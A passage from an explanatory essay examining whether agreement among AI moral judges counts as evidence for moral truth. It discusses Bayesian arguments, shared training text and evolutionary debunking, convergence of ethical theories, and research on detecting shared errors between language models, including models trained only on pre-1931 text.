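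The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simple general principles. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performers about morality. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of several of the best performers, so that the quirks of any one would matter less.

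If a system that relied on intuitions and a system that relied on principles reached the same verdict, a fault in either way of reasoning would be a less likely explanation for their agreement. The members of today's AI panels come from different companies, but nobody chose them for their different ways of reasoning.

Shulman's test would not expose a fault in the systems' moral starting points, though. Two systems could be equally good at proving theorems and predicting elections even if only one treated animal pain as morally important. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that careful reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more consistent, and that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Commenters on Forethought's website discussed also testing the systems on philosophical questions whose answers people feel sure of, but one objected that somebody would still need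 a way to decide which answers to mark as right.

*Awesome Evidence for Morality*, by hazemhasan, argues that people could find evidence for moral realism by building different kinds of AI philosopher. If the AIs all concluded that eating animals is bad, hazemhasan would count this as evidence for the verdict and for the existence of moral truths. Stars that spelled out "Kant is right about everything" would also make Kant's ethics seem more likely to be true, but nobody can go out and look for a message like that. Building AI philosophers is an engineering job that people might actually do. A further thought experiment is to simulate the minds of very different animals, such as octopuses, raise them to human intelligence and see whether their moral intuitions match.

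hazemhasan admits that a shared bias could explain such agreement, and claims only that agreement is more likely if there are moral facts than if there aren't. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is. Suppose someone thinks that realism is as likely as not:

- Systems that learned from the same text might agree 90 per cent of the time if realism is true and 80 per cent of the time if it is false. Their agreement raises the probability of realism from 50 to about 53 per cent.
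- Minds with almost nothing in common might agree 50 per cent of the time if realism is true and 10 per cent of the time if it is false. Their agreement raises the probability to about 83 per cent.

Anyone who counts agreement as evidence for realism also has to count disagreement as evidence against it. With the numbers for systems that learned from the same text, disagreement would lower the probability of realism from 50 to 33 per cent, a much bigger change than agreement would make. Madur's five models disagreed on 21 of 100 scenarios. The models are not the expert philosophers hazemhasan has in mind, but anyone who cites agreement among today's models as evidence for moral truth also has to count the disagreement on those 21 scenarios.

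hazemhasan thinks it would also help if the systems agreed only that some theory, such as utilitarianism, is false. That seems weaker. Some anti-realists, called error theorists, hold that no act is really right or wrong, so they reject utilitarianism too. Agreement that it is false is therefore just what they would expect.

### Should the number of AI philosophers matter?

Readers of hazemhasan's post raised several objections, including that anyone who can design minds can make them believe any ethical theory, so the minds' agreement may show only what the designer wanted. hazemhasan replied that designers could try to avoid this, perhaps by increasing the capacity of existing simulated minds or by letting simulated populations evolve for millions of generations.

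The critic wasn't satisfied with either suggestion, because improved copies of human minds would start with human intuitions, and natural selection would eventually favour minds that believe they ought to have as many descendants as possible, whether or not that is true. hazemhasan accepted the point about natural selection, but another reader replied that human evolution hadn't produced this belief. That is a fair reply to the prediction, but the critic needs only the weaker point that selection spreads beliefs because they help their holders reproduce. The worry about designers also applies to current systems, because companies already train their assistants to handle moral questions in the ways the companies prefer.

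The same critic argued that an AI philosopher that had discovered what morality is should be able to explain its reasons, and that people could judge those reasons instead of relying on how many AI philosophers agree. hazemhasan had answered a similar point, about trusting a creator who gives no reasons, with the example of vaccines. Someone who learns that 90 per cent of scientists think vaccines work has good reason to believe it without looking at each scientist's evidence.

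Scientists have earned that trust through a track record, as hazemhasan notes, and AI moral judges don't have one. The critic is right about arguments that people can follow, where more systems mainly help catch slips. The number of systems that agree matters more when an argument is too long or difficult for anyone to check. Mathematicians can give such an argument to a proof assistant. A program could also check whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true.

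### When every system learned from human writing

Nobody has to imagine custom-built minds to see how AI systems might agree for the wrong reason. Today's language models learned most of what they can say about right and wrong from human writing. Suppose that moral truth can influence their verdicts only through that writing. Let M be the claim that the nurse's lie was wrong, T everything that people have written, and V the panel's unanimous verdict. By Bayes' rule,

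odds of M given T and V = odds of M given T × [P(V, if T and M) / P(V, if T and not M)].

If the systems respond only to the writing, then given T, they are equally likely to condemn the lie whether or not it was wrong. The fraction in brackets is therefore 1, and their verdict adds no evidence beyond the writing itself, however many systems agree.

In practice nobody knows T, because it is too much for anyone to read. A panel's verdict can show a user which answer the writing favours, and that is some evidence about the nurse if human moral writing is right more often than not. But the writing limits the panel's accuracy, as shared evidence did for Dietrich and List's jurors. If the writing favours the correct verdict on 70 per cent of such questions, a panel that reads it perfectly will be right 70 per cent of the time.

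*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), a paper about an early AI moral judge called Delphi, describes how realists could be more hopeful about human opinion. When many people guess the number of marbles in a jar, the average is often close, and many people's moral judgments might similarly average out near the truth. Averaging works if people are about as likely to guess too high as too low. If the glass magnifies the marbles and everyone guesses too high, more guesses won't help. Enslaved people wrote very little of what survives about slavery, so for centuries there was no reason to expect the mistakes in that writing to cancel out.

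*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) reports that some realists picture AI as a "moral microscope" that could detect facts about right and wrong. It also cites Klincewicz and Frank's warning that, without a reliable way to find out moral facts, such a system may treat a bias as a moral fact. If several systems learned the same bias, they would all appear to detect the same moral fact.

The argument from Bayes' rule does not account for what people can learn by reasoning. Mathematicians had known the basic assumptions behind the four-colour theorem for decades before Appel and Haken proved it in 1976, but they still learned something because nobody had been able to derive the theorem. An AI system might similarly work out a consequence of moral principles that people already accept, such as what the duty to keep promises requires when the person who received the promise later develops dementia. People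 could learn from this because, unlike a perfect reasoner who had read everything, they do not already know every consequence of their principles.

AI systems could also find contradictions in what people believe. Many people find all three of these claims plausible:

1. It is wrong to cause animals serious pain for a small benefit.
2. Buying factory-farmed meat causes animals serious pain for a small benefit.
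3. Buying factory-farmed meat isn't wrong.

The three claims can't all be true. Suppose someone hadn't noticed this and gave each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all three were true would be 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Ruling that out lowers the probability of each claim to (0.9 − 0.729)/(1 − 0.729), or about 63 per cent. This large drop comes from logic, without any new moral evidence.

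If several systems report the contradiction, a user can confirm it in a minute. Deciding which claim to give up is harder, and a shared bias could return at that step. A panel might unanimously reject the first claim because most human writing treats animals as unimportant.

Agreement among AI systems would be most persuasive if it contradicted the material they learned from. *Against Coercion* (2026) considers two reasons why an AI system might share human values. Moral values may be objective, so that AI can discover them, or the system may have adopted values that evolved in humans. Either reason could explain why systems agree with the people they learned from. But suppose several systems learned only from writing that defended slavery, were never rewarded for criticising it, and all condemned it anyway. They couldn't simply be repeating what they had read. A shared quirk of their training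 might still explain the result, but *Against Coercion* argues that if moral realism is true, a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values even against its designers' wishes.

### Evolution as a common source

Human writers' values also have a common source. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Parents who felt bound to look after their children had more surviving descendants, and today nearly everybody believes that parents have this duty.

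Street uses this to pose a dilemma for realists. They might say natural selection has no connection with moral truth, in which case it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led people to true moral beliefs. Or they might say selection favoured true moral beliefs because knowing the truth helped people survive. Street thinks the second answer is poor science because there is a simpler explanation. The belief that parents should care for their children helped people survive because it made parents care for their children, and it would have done so even if it were false.

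Charles Darwin remarked that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A panel of AI systems trained on those people's writings would presumably agree with them. Training each system on a different set of writings wouldn't make their agreement better evidence of moral truth, because all the authors would share the same evolutionary history.

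One realist reply, from David Enoch, assumes that survival is generally good. Natural selection favoured moral beliefs that help people survive, so if survival is good, many of those beliefs will be true, even though moral truth had no influence on evolution. *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, a research plan from Uppsala University, groups this with explanations that trace a belief to something only "indirectly related" to its truth but still leave the belief justified. An obvious objection is that the reply assumes a moral truth to defend moral beliefs. Realists can answer that any defence of the reliability of the senses also has to rely on some of the senses.

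A similar reply could defend AI judges. Developers reward their systems for honest and helpful answers. If honesty and helpfulness are good, this training will push the systems towards many true verdicts, even if no moral fact influenced the training. But this defence depends on the assumption about what is good. It can't help with a question on which honesty and kindness conflict, as they do in the nurse's case, unless the developers happened to reward the right balance between them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss more broadly how arguments like Street's bear on the values people try to give AI.

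### When rival moral theories agree

Philosophers have argued about the value of agreement between moral theories for longer than they have about agreement between AI systems. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival theories agree about which acts are wrong. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, sets out the main steps:

1. Kantians should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will.
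2. These are the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, so they are also the ones that consequentialists, who judge by results, should follow.
3. They are very probably also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which are the ones that contractualists look for.

Parfit concluded that the three groups "are climbing the same mountain on different sides". He hoped this would help answer a well-known argument against realism, that if even the most careful thinkers disagree about ethics, there may be no truth for them to find.

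Many critics doubt that the theories really agree. Baumann grants that they do but says this isn't enough, because they still give incompatible explanations of why an act is right. A consequentialist thinks an act is right because of its results alone, and a Kantian who accepted this would no longer be a Kantian. Baumann compares them to scientific theories that fit the same observations but contradict each other about what lies behind them, so the observations alone can't show which is true. Baumann argues that if nothing favours one moral theory over its rivals, we shouldn't regard any of them as true.

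This objection is stronger against claims about why acts are wrong than against claims about which acts are wrong. A passenger can know that a train is late without knowing what delayed it. *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge* considers a reply of this kind and suggests that anti-realists should deny that a verdict has double or triple support just because two or three theories imply it.

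Agreement between moral theories can support a verdict. Suppose someone thinks that Kantianism has a 30 per cent chance of being the true theory, consequentialism 30 per cent and contractualism 20 per cent, and that at most one of them is true. A verdict that follows from all three is true if any of them is, so it is at least 80 per cent likely. This support comes from adding the theories' probabilities, so the theories don't need to have reached the verdict independently. But the argument won't persuade a sceptic who thinks that all three theories are probably false, so it can't be used to establish moral realism.

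In *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory*, Kappel, Andersen and colleagues (2026) ask why agreement between the major ethical theories should make anyone more confident in their shared advice. They conclude that this is harder to explain than most people would probably think, even setting aside moral scepticism.

Part of the difficulty may be that the theories have influenced one another. *Looking back and ahead* considers one explanation in which rival schools revised their theories over decades in response to each other's objections, which brought their verdicts closer together. Consequentialists, for example, kept changing their account of what makes an outcome good. If every school revises its theory until it gives the verdict most philosophers already find obvious, the theories will agree on that verdict whether or not it is true. Folke Tersman leads a 2024–2027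 project at the Institute for Futures Studies on whether ethical traditions have a "hidden" convergence of this sort.

AI companies may produce the same effect. If each one retrains its assistant whenever an answer causes a scandal, the assistants will come to agree on the questions that have caused scandals. Their agreement on a question that no company had thought of would be better evidence of moral truth.

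Agreement can also grow for reasons unrelated to argument. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral debates have tended to end in agreement, and that this supports realism. His argument works only if people came to agree because they had good reasons. If an empire imposes its marriage laws on ten provinces, people in all ten may sincerely approve of them three centuries later, but their agreement only shows that the empire's schools and courts were effective.

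### How independent do judges have to be?

Demanding complete independence could discredit a lot of ordinary knowledge. In *The Epistemology of Agreement and the Independence Thesis*, Lougheed describes Sally, a non-scientist who believes in evolution and climate change because the vast majority of experts do. The experts have read one another's research, so most probably didn't reach their views independently. If only independent agreement counts, Sally has much less support for her beliefs than most people think. Lougheed sees this as a problem that needs an answer, not as a reason to doubt the science.

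*The Wisdom of the Crowd* suggests a more useful standard, that people's beliefs are independent to the extent that they aren't open to the same doubts about reliability. Climate scientists talk to each other constantly, but a doubt about thermometers near cities is no reason to doubt ice cores or satellites. The Uppsala plan also draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who distinguishes communication from deference. Unlike the followers of Goldman's guru, people who listen to others' arguments and then judge for themselves may become more reliable.

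By this standard, agreement among Sally's experts is better evidence than agreement among an AI panel, because the experts use different evidence, even though they communicate. The AI systems never communicate, but someone who doubts one of them because it learned from biased writing has the same reason to doubt the rest.

The standard does not settle when two thinkers count as using the same method, a gap noted in the plan. Every current panel has only one method if learning from human writing counts as a single method, but a panel may have several if each model's way of reasoning counts as its own. It seems best to answer this question separately for each doubt, because several models can protect a user against one model's reasoning error even when they give no protection against a prejudice in their training text.

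Even good agreement may confirm only how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, without adding to that support. In an example from *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, you study some complicated weather data and become, say, 70 per cent confident that next year will be unusually rainy. An expert then tells you that the data justify exactly that degree of confidence. You now have more reason to trust your reading of the data, but you should still be 70 per cent confident of rain. Similarly, if one AI system says that the arguments slightly favour assisted suicide and four others agree, the user has learned only that the arguments slightly favour it.

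*Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism* likewise distinguishes agreement that gives people a new reason for a belief from agreement that supports their interpretation of the reasons they already had. It also argues that people can use moral agreement to support their beliefs only if they take moral disagreement seriously as a threat to those beliefs. A user who would ignore a panel that contradicted her isn't entitled to feel reassured when it agrees with her.

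### Can anything cross-check a moral fact?

Some people doubt that agreement could ever support a moral claim, because moral facts don't seem to cause anything. Two thermometers can check each other because the temperature affects both, but the wrongness of a lie doesn't seem to affect anyone's nerves or a computer's circuits. On this view, no judge can detect the wrongness, so a second judge can't confirm what the first one found.

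Many philosophers think that mathematical facts have no causes or effects either, but people cross-check them all the time. Gonthier's work on the four-colour theorem is one example, and multiplication is a simpler one. To multiply 17 by 24, one person might work out 17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 = 408, and another might work out 20 × 24 − 3 × 24 = 480 − 72 = 408. If 408 were wrong, they would have had to make different mistakes that led to the same number. The check works because both people followed rules that lead to the right answer when applied correctly, which doesn't require the number 408 to have any effect on them.

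In a 1973 article about mathematics, Paul Benacerraf asked how people can know about things that have no effects. This is still a puzzle, but mathematicians can check each other's work without solving it, so it doesn't prevent moral cross-checks either.

Some realists think that moral facts have effects. *Meta-ethics and AI* describes naturalists, who identify moral facts with natural properties that people can discover. If being wrong were the same as causing avoidable suffering, wrongness would have many effects, and AI systems could help to measure them. But no measurement could show that the two are the same.

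Moral arguments can support each other much as calculations do. If a verdict is false, every argument for it must have a false premise or a faulty step. One argument against the nurse's lie is that the patient has a right to decide how to spend his last weeks. Another is that patients will stop trusting nurses if nurses lie. If each argument has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fault, and the faults are independent, the chance that both arguments are faulty is 4 per cent. The verdict is therefore at least 96 per cent likely to be true.

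The comparison fails for premises, because separate proofs in mathematics usually share their basic assumptions and so their agreement doesn't test them. Several proofs show that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but they all depend on Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, so no number of them can show that the assumption holds on a particular surface. It fails on a globe, where a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles.

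This is rarely a problem for mathematicians, because they seldom disagree about the assumptions behind ordinary work. When they do consider different assumptions, as in geometry, they can study both sets and say that each is true of its own kind of surface. Moral disagreements are mostly about premises, and a nurse answering a patient's question can't both lie and tell the truth. If all the AI models on a panel condemn the lie because they put the patient's autonomy first, their agreement is good evidence that the verdict follows from that priority. Whether autonomy should come first is a separate question, and the models in Russo and colleagues' study mentioned autonomy about four times as often as people did.

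### What agreement means without moral realism

Philosophers who reject realism can also learn something from a panel, but they disagree about what. Some think moral truth depends on what people would value after careful reflection. On that view, a panel's judgments can still be right or wrong, and its dependence on human writing is less of a fault, because people's writing is a natural place to look for what they value.

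Bentham's Bulldog suggests that AI would find moral facts of this kind easier to ascertain, because what people would care about in other circumstances can be verified. Researchers could give people more time and information and see whether they moved towards the panel's verdict. This could expose a bias from post-training. If models recommend doing nothing because their developers made them cautious, people who think longer about the same dilemma shouldn't become more inclined to do nothing. The check would be rough, since nobody can give volunteers ideal conditions for reflection.

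Expressivists hold that moral statements express attitudes, such as approval, rather than describing facts. *Meta-ethics and AI* notes that a system built on this view could learn to predict what people approve of and adapt to different cultures. But it would tend to repeat entrenched prejudices and would have no principled way to settle a conflict between attitudes. When commenters split evenly over a dilemma, they share no common attitude for a panel to report, so a unanimous verdict from the panel must come from something else.

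Anti-realists can also explain why very different minds might agree. A society devoted to building cathedrals and one devoted to breeding racehorses would both get more done if their members kept promises and didn't steal, so both would probably come to condemn theft. Rules like these are useful for almost any goal, so thoughtful minds might converge on them even if there were no moral facts to discover. Other values, such as concern for animals, may depend on peculiarities of human history, and minds with a different history might never share them.

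Some people expect the moral views of reflective minds to converge substantially, and would treat whatever those minds agreed on as a working substitute for moral truth. Others point out that people's values might drift apart the longer they reflected, or that the agreement among humans may be partly conformity. Minds with different values could also strike a bargain without converging. For example, two heirs might split a house equally to avoid going to court, while each still thinks they deserved all of it.

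Agreement about theft or promises is poor evidence for realism, because both realists and anti-realists expect it. Agreement that served nobody's goals would be harder for anti-realists to explain. For example, very different minds might all conclude that it would be good to relieve the pain of a wild animal on an uninhabited island, even though they would gain nothing by it. If they had also learned from separate sources, a realist could reasonably count their agreement as evidence. Current AI panels can't provide such evidence, because their members all learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about kindness to animals.

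## Can shared moral error be found or reduced?

The members of every current AI panel learned from human writing, so they probably share some moral mistakes. People who want to rely on such a panel can try to find those mistakes or assemble judges that share fewer of them. Researchers have made some progress on both, mostly with questions that have an answer key.

### Why votes alone can't show a shared mistake

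If two AI systems give the same verdict on 90 of 100 acts, all 90 verdicts may be right, or 40 may be wrong because both systems learned the same prejudice. The votes would be identical in both cases, so no calculation based only on the votes can show which is true. Gorbett and colleagues prove this for pairs of opposite claims. Two judges who both accept one claim and reject its opposite cast the same votes whether they are both right or both wrong.

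Statisticians have still tried to work out judges' accuracy from their votes. The best-known method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, relies on the fact that accurate judges with independent errors often agree. In a simple case, three judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right with probability *a*. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate of

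*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

If the judges agree 82 per cent of the time, *a* must be 0.9 or 0.1. The votes fit both values equally well, so the statistician has to assume that they are right more often than not, which gives 0.9.

The method also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which is in doubt for an AI panel. If the judges copy a common source, the formula overestimates their accuracy, and the overestimate grows as they copy more. Suppose they are right 90 per cent of the time but copy on half the questions. They then agree 91 per cent of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 95 per cent. If they copied on every question, it would give 100 per cent.

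Gorbett and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. False agreement can't exceed the more accurate judge's error rate, so an estimate of that rate should give an upper limit. But measured false agreement exceeded the estimated limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models on film reviews and 9 of 105 pairs on simple facts.

A newer method, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), does not assume that judges are independent. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's quality and other things that sway several judges at once, such as a liking for long answers. It can separate these influences without an answer key, using information about which judges' scores rise and fall together. On 12 public tests, it reduced error by up to 26.8 per cent compared with other ways of combining scores.

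However, the scores don't show which influence is quality. Zhao and colleagues usually assume it is the one that affects the judges most strongly overall. Where that is doubtful, they suggest using a few examples that people have rated, or choosing the influence that affects the judges most evenly. With moral questions, the strongest common influence might be a preference for inaction, and the rated examples would be a small answer key. The method could show that two tendencies lie behind a panel's verdicts, but someone would still have to decide which one reflects right and wrong.

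Comparing AI judges with people can reveal a tendency that comparing the judges with each other would miss. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire, then had 151 people and three AI judges rate samples of that behaviour. On responsiveness, roughly meaning how adaptable and engaged a model is, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the people's. The judges and the models they rated may therefore have shared an idea of responsiveness that people don't have.

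Contreras treats this as suggestive because 25 models are too few to rule out a simpler explanation. Contreras also notes that adding AI judges, or checking that they agree, addresses differences between the judges but not biases they all share. In ethics, comparing a panel's judgments with people's could show where they differ, but not which side is wrong.

### Catching two judges in the same contradiction

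A judge that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. Gorbett and colleagues use this to prove that some mistakes are shared. They write pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask each judge about each claim separately. If two judges each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one.

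In their worked example, two judges assess 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both judges also accept the true claim. A researcher without an answer key can see these 6 contradictions and conclude that false agreement is at least 6 per cent. In the other 4 pairs, both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the researcher cannot tell them from pairs that both judges got right.

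The same test works on moral claims. For each of 100 acts, a researcher might ask two AI moral judges, in separate conversations, whether it is true that the act is permissible and whether it is true that the act is not permissible. Suppose the judges both accept both claims about 6 of the acts, and accept exactly one claim in common about another 80. They have then accepted the same false claim about at least 6 acts and at most 86, because all 80 of those joint verdicts could be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that votes alone can't narrow this range.

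Judges can also contradict themselves by rejecting both claims, as a model biased towards "no" might do. If exactly one of the claims is true, two judges who reject both are both wrong about the true one.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Four of their five datasets could supply pairs of opposite claims. These four datasets covered simple facts, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and whether a film review is positive.

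Contradictions at first accounted for 71 to 98 per cent of false agreement, depending on the dataset, largely because the models said yes too readily. When the researchers corrected for this, the figure fell to 30 to 78 per cent. On the three harder datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but the contradictions alone proved only that at least 2 to 11 per cent was.

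The researchers also used probes to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples with known answers, that uses the numbers inside a model to estimate whether the model is processing a true or false claim. Some probes were fitted to both claims in each pair, so they rarely contradicted themselves. On the questions about a passage, contradictions revealed only 5 per cent of the false agreement between probes of one kind. In 73 per cent of that false agreement, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

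A company could therefore improve its moral judges' results on this test without correcting their moral errors. Training them to answer opposite claims consistently would remove the contradictions but could leave a shared prejudice in place. For example, two judges that both accept "Slavery is permissible" and reject "Slavery is not permissible" are consistent, but both are wrong.

### When both moral claims could be true

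Gorbett and colleagues warn that the test's guarantee fails when both claims in a pair are true or both are false. This rarely happens with numbers but can happen with moral claims.

One cause of contradictory answers is missing detail in the question. When asked whether a nurse may lie to a dying patient, a judge might answer yes, as if the patient had asked not to hear bad news. When asked in a separate conversation whether the lie is not permissible, the same judge might also answer yes, as if the patient had begged for the truth. Each answer could be right for the case it assumes. The researcher can prevent this by stating in both questions what the patient wanted.

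Claims used as opposites should also be about the same act. "It is wrong to stay at the meeting" and "It is wrong to leave the meeting" aren't opposites if, as some philosophers believe, every option is wrong in some situations.

Some disagreements are harder to avoid through careful wording. A relativist may say that an act is permissible by one society's standards and not by another's, so that "permissible" and "not permissible" are both true in a sense. An error theorist, who holds that no act is really right or wrong, may read "not permissible" as "wrong" and reject both claims, and on that view a judge that rejects both has made no mistake. The researcher can instead ask whether it is false that the act is permissible, a denial that even an error theorist can accept. For relativists, the question would also need to specify whose standards apply.

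The test can be extended to larger sets of claims that can't all be true, such as the three claims about animal pain and factory-farmed meat. If every judge on a panel accepts all three, the panel shares at least one mistake. This needs a weaker assumption than the paired test, because it requires only that at least one of the claims is false.

### Testing on cases that nearly everyone accepts

Researchers could also give a panel moral questions whose answers almost nobody disputes, and use those answers as a key. This would catch clear failures, such as approving of torturing a child for fun. But a panel that passes may do so for reasons that won't help with a disputed question.

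Suppose a user suspects that a panel leans too far towards inaction. A biased panel and an unbiased one would both condemn a man who pushes a stranger under a train for fun, so even a thousand cases like that wouldn't reveal the bias. Schupbach's test needs a case on which the two panels might differ, such as a man who lets a toddler drown in a shallow pond because he doesn't want to ruin his shoes. A panel that excuses him has a serious bias towards inaction, but one that condemns him could still have a slight bias, strong enough to decide a finely balanced case about assisted suicide.

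Gorbett and colleagues tested how well error detection carries over from one subject to another. They trained a detector to rank claims that two models both accepted by how likely the claims were to be false. On simple facts, a reviewer who checked the top-ranked tenth would find 78 per cent of the false agreements. When the detector had learned only from the other datasets, that figure fell to 38 per cent. In 67 of 428 such transfers, a detector based on one kind of probe ranked the claims worse than chance. The loss could be smaller in ethics, because accepted and disputed moral cases may differ less than film reviews and simple facts do, but it isn't safe to assume so.

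A model called talkie shows how a moral judge can be right about some questions and badly wrong about others. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on English text from before 1931. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026, *Time Machine Experiments*) had it complete sentences with a moral verdict and a reason. Its completions described murder as "a crime so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished" and marriages between people of different races as unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". A test about murder would not have exposed the second view, and many people writing a test in 1930 might not have considered that view a mistake.

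People from a later time could more easily tell where to look for moral errors. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, 121 people talked with talkie, and many asked it about women, race and homosexuality. Participants often pointed out that the model supported equality in general but made judgments about particular groups that contradicted it. This was the same kind of contradiction as in the example about meat, and participants found it because they didn't share the model's assumptions.

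### What happens when the judges come from different families?

The easiest way to vary a panel is to choose models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using two kinds of probe:

| Type of probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
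|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the average difference between true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Based on logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors with both kinds of probe but barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. With logistic regression, this false agreement was slightly higher for mixed pairs. False agreement changed little partly because correlation accounted for only about half of it. The rest would have occurred even if errors were independent, because two models that are each wrong fairly often will sometimes be wrong together by chance.

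Two of the five families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs, which made mixing look worse than it was. When the researchers left these two models out, mixing still reduced false agreement by less than one percentage point with the first kind of probe and not at all with the second.

Individual pairs differed far more, with false agreement ranging from 0.5 to 29 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges by their measured accuracy and shared errors on realistic questions, rather than by model family. Measuring these on moral questions would require an answer key, which nobody has.

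Reading verdicts with probes instead of from the models' written answers also did little to make errors more independent. False agreement was lower with probes, at 9.1 per cent compared with 13.3 per cent, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

Developers seem to give their models somewhat different moral priorities. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' judgments of 116 short moral scenarios varied systematically between companies. But most of the models gave more weight to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than a representative sample of Americans did. Each company's larger and more capable models also differed more from the American sample. In a panel of the best model from each company, the members may therefore disagree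 about how much more fairness matters than loyalty but all agree that it matters more.

Weaker models share fewer errors with stronger ones, but they also make more errors, and nobody has a moral answer key to show whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Asking the same models in several languages is easier. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the link between moral wording and a model's verdicts varied between languages, and that this variation only partly matched differences between the cultures where those languages are spoken. So a model that answers in Russian isn't a good substitute for a Russian judge. Translation is still a useful check on wording, because a verdict that holds in five languages probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one English phrase.

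A panel could also include models with different post-training. Cheung and colleagues found that a version of Llama without chatbot training lacked the chatbot version's biases, so if the two versions agreed, those biases would be a less likely explanation for the agreement. But a model without post-training has no settled way of answering questions. Developers could instead train several copies of one model with graders who hold different moral views. That would vary what the graders reward while keeping the earlier training text the same.

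### Models that learned only from old text

Changing the training text is a bigger step. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are closely related because they all learned from the web, directly or through text that other models wrote. Several groups have trained models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built one called TypewriterLM and compared it with others on easy school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

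| Model | Dates of its English text | Billions of parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.22 | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model (multilingual) | Up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4% |

There are also models for other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained only on text written before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a classical Chinese model whose training text ends in 1840. A panel of one such model each in English, Polish and Chinese would share much less training text than a panel of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

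Few people have asked these models moral questions. To study how meeting such a model affects people today, Yakura and colleagues chose 12 questions from long-running opinion surveys. Most of the questions were first asked decades ago, including one from 1936 about a married woman who earns money although her husband could support her. The researchers sampled talkie's answers repeatedly and generally kept the most common position. After talking with it, participants rated people of a century ago lower on how much they had valued kindness and honesty, at 4.66 out of 7 instead of 5.49.

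Yakura and colleagues warn against treating talkie's verdicts as what people believed in 1930. The model was trained on text that somebody could write, publish and preserve, so it mostly reflects people with education and connections rather than their domestic servants, who left much less writing.

The models are also less separate from the present than their dates suggest. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and had some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, because the filters missed some later text. Talkie's post-training is a more serious problem for a moral panel. Levine and colleagues first used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers and used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 for a final round. They acknowledge that this inevitably gives talkie some modern habits. Claude's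 influence might therefore partly explain any agreement between the two on a moral question.

Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this with TypewriterLM. They took the example answers from documents written before 1913, and a program rejected any answer that used words missing from its source, apart from a short list of common ones. Modern models still wrote some of the questions and chose which examples to keep, but this influence is much weaker than having Claude grade the answers.

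Talkie also allows the clean experiment that earlier studies of shared errors lacked. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on text from the web. Talkie scored lower on average, though removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge questions. The researchers suspect that poor scans of old pages explain part of the rest. Researchers could now give both models the same moral questions and count how often they agree. If the two agreed far less often than two equally capable models both trained on web text, that would be good evidence that shared text causes much of the agreement on today's panels.

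Agreement between an old-text model and a modern one is harder to interpret. It makes the verdict less likely to be a recent fashion. But modern models have probably learned from many of the same old books, and today's moral writing grew out of older work, so a prejudice that people held in 1900 and still hold could affect both models.

### Judging before any discussion

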